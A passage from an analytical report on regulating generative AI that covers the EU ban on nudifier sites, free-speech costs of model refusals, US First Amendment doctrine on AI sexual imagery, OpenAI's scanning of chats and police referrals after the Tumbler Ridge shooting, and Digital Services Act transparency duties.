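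The first finding has limits too. A site that stays online may not be breaking the ban, because a nudifier that reliably collected consent could be legal. A checkbox is unlikely to be enough, because a user can tick it without asking the person depicted, and the site would have no evidence that that person agreed. The audit also took place on the ban's first day, before any regulator could have completed a case. It shows that the approaching ban did not persuade most operators to leave, even though the Regulation had been published more than four months earlier, in July.

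Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process uploads or legal protection for testers, who could use real photographs donated for the purpose. The second option resembles Britain's plan for CSAM testing. It would fill the gap in Indicator's own audit, because testers could upload a consenting volunteer's photograph without giving the site any evidence of consent.

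### Limits of jurisdiction

The EU's ban covers companies based outside the EU. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act binds anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. But a regulator can't easily collect a fine from a firm with no staff or assets in Europe, and it may not even know who runs the site.

Operators who do respond often choose geoblocking, which means turning away visitors whose internet addresses are in certain countries. In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company whose nudifiers were drawing about 100,000 Australian visits a month. By November, the company had blocked Australian users. Similarly, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudifier, £50,000 for lacking age checks, and the company blocked British visitors. The fine was for letting children in because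 the Online Safety Act had no rule against digitally undressing adults.

Geoblocking only partly solves the problem for a regulator. A site that blocks British visitors no longer serves the British public, which is usually all that Ofcom can demand, although Ofcom has warned such services not to promote ways around the block. Teenagers who look for a nudifier on impulse may give up, but anyone with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, can still get in. The site also still works in other countries, so a man in a country without such a law can use it to make a fake nude of a woman in Britain or Australia.

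Geoblocking is also a weak remedy for downloadable models. When Civitai blocked British users in July 2025, those who had already downloaded its models kept them, and people in Britain could still find many of the same files on other sites.

Regulators who cannot reach an operator can turn to the companies that serve it. Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites still relied on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them, and that at least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen. Those firms have offices and revenue to lose in the countries that made the laws. The Commission took a first step in that direction on the day the ban began, when it sent requests to the app stores, Google Search and Meta.

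## What does moderation at the generator cost in speech, privacy and accountability?

The cost to speech is limited as long as providers refuse different things, because a user refused by one model can try another or do without one. The privacy cost is harder to avoid. Providers of hosted models can read what people type, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed private chats to the police. Accountability is the weakest point, since when a provider closes someone's account or reports them, that person depends mostly on procedures the provider chose.

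### Rules for a billion users

When a platform deletes a post, the author can still publish it elsewhere, but someone who can't draw, or who writes poorly in the language they need, may have nothing to publish if a model refuses to help. The scale is also new for a tool of expression. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so one change to its rules affects what all of them can make with its models.

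On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. The restricted details include reconstructions of attacks, how attackers got their weapons, and detailed comparisons of the harm they did, according to a blog's summary of the announcement, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason, even if the information is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about firearms from teenagers, even when a question "appears harmless", according to Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on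 violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

A model's limits on writing about school shootings apply to criminologists and novelists as well as would-be attackers. Anyone with a good library loses little, since the facts remain in print. But a determined attacker can find them there too, so the limits can do little to stop one, and the case for them depends on people who would not look any further.

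In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, a 2024 law article, Abiri argues that chatbots continue a trend rather than break with the past. Search engines and social networks had already moved control over information from many local media organisations to three or four global companies. He argues that people cannot trust such companies because their business models reward attention more than accuracy and because they are remote from the communities they serve. Facebook bans slurs, for example, but local culture determines which words are slurs and when people may use them. Abiri wants local charities, news organisations and universities to write the detailed rules for their own region, and developers to refine regional versions of their models.

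The comparison between generative models and search engines holds for concentration of power but less well for refusals, because a model that refuses denies a person help with their own words, rather than access to someone else's.

Localising the rules can also restrict speech. Chinese providers' models must already refuse material that the government considers subversive. Abiri envisages civil society rather than ministries setting the rules, but there is little difference between the two where a government controls the universities and the press.

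Governments can also press a provider without passing a law. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) lists ways in which the American administration has used its power against speech since January 2025, such as barring the Associated Press from press events for refusing to adopt its preferred geographic terms, and making arts grants depend on rejecting projects that it says promote gender ideology. Those targets were not model providers, but providers are open to the same treatment. Having only a few companies to deal with makes both regulation and informal pressure easier. If a model stops answering a question after a private meeting between officials and its provider, the user has no order to challenge in court.

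The reply to all these worries is that a refusal by one provider silences nobody. Models differ so much in what they refuse that users can often find another that will comply, and anyone who can write can still write the story themselves. This reply is good for text but weaker for video, which few people can make by hand. It is weaker still when a model writes a blander story without telling the user, because a user who doesn't notice the moderation has no reason to go elsewhere. It fails when a government or a payment firm imposes one rule on every provider.

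### How far the First Amendment reaches

Mei reads American law as giving generated material strong protection, even when it does harm, and offers three reasons. Generated posts, pictures and reviews carry ideas, unlike a car alarm or a satnav's directions. Listeners have their own right to receive ideas, and the Supreme Court has protected corporate speakers for that reason, so it doesn't matter that the speaker is a machine. People are also involved throughout, designing the systems, writing the prompts and reading the results.

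Harmful material then loses protection only if it fits an established exception. The Supreme Court has refused to add exceptions without a long tradition of regulating the speech concerned, and it rejected proposed ones for depictions of animal cruelty and for violent video games sold to children. Pornography loses protection if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a shameful interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

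Mei argues that AI-made sexual images generally fail the first part of this test, because many people make them as experiments, parody or play. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because by Mei's own account the test looks at the character of the work, not its maker's intentions. Mei also relies partly on a study in which people who had made sexual deepfakes said they did it out of curiosity or as a joke, which is what one would expect them to say. A better reason why many fake nudes escape the obscenity exception is that they show a naked body but no sexual conduct.

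That leaves laws based on consent. All fifty states and the District of Columbia prohibit sharing real intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Courts in Vermont and Minnesota upheld such laws under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason for the restriction. They accepted as that reason the harm to the person shown, such as severe distress and a change in how the people around them see them. Mei doubts that this reason applies to fakes, because a fake reveals nothing private, usually starts from a photograph that the person had made public, and is not a claim that the person did what it shows.

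A convincing fake that classmates pass around causes the distress and loss of standing that those courts described, so Mei's argument seems too broad for shared pictures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only fakes that could pass for authentic images, the kind most likely to make people believe something false about the woman in them. Mei's argument is stronger for a picture that its maker never shows to anyone, because none of the harms the courts counted has occurred. An American version of the English offence of creating such a picture would be much harder to defend in court.

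Mei's argument concerns output, but banning the tool raises a further difficulty. If most of what an image generator makes is protected speech, banning the generator blocks much lawful expression to stop some that is unlawful, while banning an adapter trained to reproduce one abused child blocks almost no lawful expression. The breadth of Minnesota's nudification law is therefore its weak point, though the court has not yet ruled on the free-speech question.

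The First Amendment also protects refusals. According to Mei, the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free flow of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. Texas and Florida tried to stop platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Mei expects courts to strike down such rules as interference with editorial judgement. A model provider could make a stronger version of this argument, because its own system would have to produce the words. Americans may therefore have a constitutional right to make and read generated material but no right to have any company generate it. Mei considers this a failure of the doctrine and wants courts to rebuild it around democratic participation.

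### Who reads a private chat

OpenAI describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems, including classifiers, hash matching and models that reason about the text, scan what users write and upload. Trained staff then review what was flagged, along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a more detailed investigation. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company tells the police.

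Users were angry when they first learned of this. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that OpenAI had disclosed it in the middle of a long post about mental health. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company's stated reason, the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

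Human review is necessary because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose that one user in ten million is planning an attack, which would be 120 people among 1.2 billion. Suppose also that a detector catches all 120 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of everybody else. It would still flag about 12,000 harmless people, and the share of flags that are correct would be

120 / (120 + 12,000) ≈ 1 percent

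These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result. Strangers have to read the private conversations of many innocent people to find each guilty one. If the company skips this review, the police visit the innocent people instead.

### Tumbler Ridge and after

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

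OpenAI's vice-president for global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The automated system had flagged the account, and a reviewer had considered a referral but found no sign of credible and imminent planning. The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Her victims' families are suing. Their complaint, quoted by the AI Incident Database, alleges that she followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account after a ban.

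According to CGTN (2026), OpenAI first defended itself publicly by saying that it weighs users' privacy against public safety and tries to avoid the unintended effects of referring people too readily. Within days it had retreated from much of that position. Canadian ministers summoned the company to a meeting, and two days later O'Leary wrote that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider a referral. She said the company would report the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria some months before the attack, but it promised direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of returning users only after the meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town.

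Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented a shooting in February. The chat was not the only warning. Seek Your Sounds notes that the game platform Roblox had banned her account over a game that encouraged a virtual shooting spree, and that she had posted publicly about her interest in mass shooters.

Referrals to law enforcement are now routine. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes that it did not say which countries' police received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so it made about one referral for every six million users, and an ordinary user is very unlikely to be referred. The chance that a reviewer reads a user's chat is higher, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

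Two cases show what can happen after OpenAI reports a user to law enforcement. In Brazil, according to Rijo, police arrested a farmer who they allege spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. In Florida, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story. The ex-girlfriend had kept screenshots of his threatening messages to her, so the police had evidence from outside the chat. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

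In Florida, the file the police received contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says the same of his client's case. The replies could show that the model had steered a user towards violence, that he was writing a story with it, or that it had urged him to get help. They are also evidence about the company's product, which the Tumbler Ridge families allege contributed to the killings. Whatever OpenAI's reason for leaving them out, a provider has too much influence over a case if it chooses which half of a conversation the police see.

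Anthropic has also reported users. In a blog post titled *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals in six weeks, one over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and says the company has published no threshold for either.

### A threat to friends and a threat to a machine

If the Florida man had written the same sentence in a group chat, his friends would have known whether he talks like that, whether he owns a gun and how he took the break-up. They could have called him, warned her or contacted the police. If the chat were encrypted, the company running it could not have read the message. No one who knew him saw what he typed to ChatGPT. Software flagged it, and a stranger had to judge from the text whether he meant it.

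This supports arguments both against and for having the provider raise an alarm. He had threatened nobody in the chat, any more than if he had written in a diary, and people tell a chatbot things because they assume no person is listening. If they stop assuming that, some who might have taken its advice to get help will say nothing. The argument for an alarm is that no person is reading, so only the provider can raise one, and that a chatbot, unlike a diary, replies.

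The second argument seems stronger when someone states a plan to kill a particular woman by a particular date. It weakens as the criteria for referral loosen. Once a referral no longer needs a target, a method or a time, reviewers are judging a person's mood without knowing the person as a friend would.

Abiri borrows a partial remedy from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who would give companies that hold personal information duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers. These duties would help most with commercial use of chats, which matters now that OpenAI plans to sell advertising inside ChatGPT across Europe. They would not settle when a provider should break confidentiality. A phone maker might avoid that problem by keeping the result of a check on the user's device, but a provider of hosted chats cannot, because the chats are already on its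 servers.

### Reasons, appeals and reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post to give the author a statement of reasons and a way to appeal, and to publish regular reports on its moderation. These duties fit generative models badly because the Act defines moderation as acting on material that users provide, and when a model refuses to generate a picture, there is no picture to act on.

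The Digital Services Act (DSA) has nonetheless begun to reach chatbots. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list data access for researchers, transparency reporting, risk assessments and audits among the duties that will apply to its search function from January 2027. They think the ordinary chat function might count as a related system, which OpenAI would then have to assess too, but that is untested. Abiri had argued that the DSA suited generative AI better than the AI Act does, but doubted that it applied. The designation partly answers that doubt.

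The duties on that list serve regulators, auditors, researchers and the public. They could reveal that ChatGPT refuses too many questions about contraception, for example, but an individual user would not learn from them why it refused her question.

Florida and Texas have tried to make platforms more accountable to users. Florida's law requires a platform to send the user a written notice within seven days of removing a post, with a thorough explanation, and the Texas law requires platforms to report on complaints twice a year. Mei expects courts to strike down such duties as compelled speech. The Texas law would not cover a private chatbot anyway, because it applies to services where users communicate with one another.

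That leaves what companies offer. OpenAI says people can appeal "enforcement decisions", such as a ban, and that it reviews the appeals "to confirm the outcome", which suggests the review may favour the original decision. It already publishes yearly transparency reports under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as a search engine in these reports since 2024. It also publishes figures on government requests for user data and on its reports of child abuse material. The first column below comes from OpenAI's report for late 2025, the second from its *Trust & transparency* page.

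| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account data without the content of chats | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 309 | 794 |

Requests to OpenAI for data grew more than two and a half times in half a year. In the earlier period, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests, so it does not grant every request.

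OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times the rate of its violence referrals, though it notes that one user or file can lead to several reports. The difference makes sense, because uploading an abuse image is itself an offence, while a violent sentence may be fiction.

The figures on government requests and child abuse material do not cover refused requests, banned accounts or successful appeals. Users would need that data to judge how fairly the company moderates. OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to publish bans, referrals by country, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, or the error rate of its age estimates.

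Providers have fair reasons not to explain each refusal in detail or offer an appeal. They handle billions of requests, detailed explanations would teach some people how to evade the filter, and rewording a request takes seconds, which is faster than any appeal. The model may also be unable to explain why a filter stopped a request. These reasons don't apply to bans and police reports, which are rare enough for a person to explain and serious enough to deserve outside review. Someone reported to the police may not find out until an officer arrives.

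### Who gains from an open outlet, and who pays

Anyone who can run a model at home has no company refusing their requests, scanning their chats or reporting them. This helps the novelist whose chats about a massacre keep ending, the biologist whose lawful work a hosted model refuses, and people who want to ask about an illness without leaving a record. It also helps people whose government dictates what hosted models may say, although a downloaded Chinese model may keep its political refusals until someone retrains it. Large providers benefit too. OpenAI could shelve erotica for adults without much outcry partly because people who wanted it could get it elsewhere.

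The men who make fake nudes of colleagues also benefit, and most of the people harmed are not users. Almost all the Civitai models that reproduced real people depicted women. Children whose abuse photographs have been used to train adapters are harmed the most, and they had no say in whether the weights were public. Arguments about users' freedom tend to leave these people out because they take no part in the exchange between a person and a model.

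The benefits and harms of open weights come from partly different files. Much of the benefit to speech and privacy comes from text models and general image models. The documented sexual abuse depends heavily on adapters for particular people and acts, and on image and video models that their developers published with few precautions. A ban on adapters made from known victims' photographs would not restrict a novelist, but a ban on all open weights would greatly reduce the benefits to speech and privacy. It would also make every refusal by a hosted model more serious, because the user could no longer run an open model instead.
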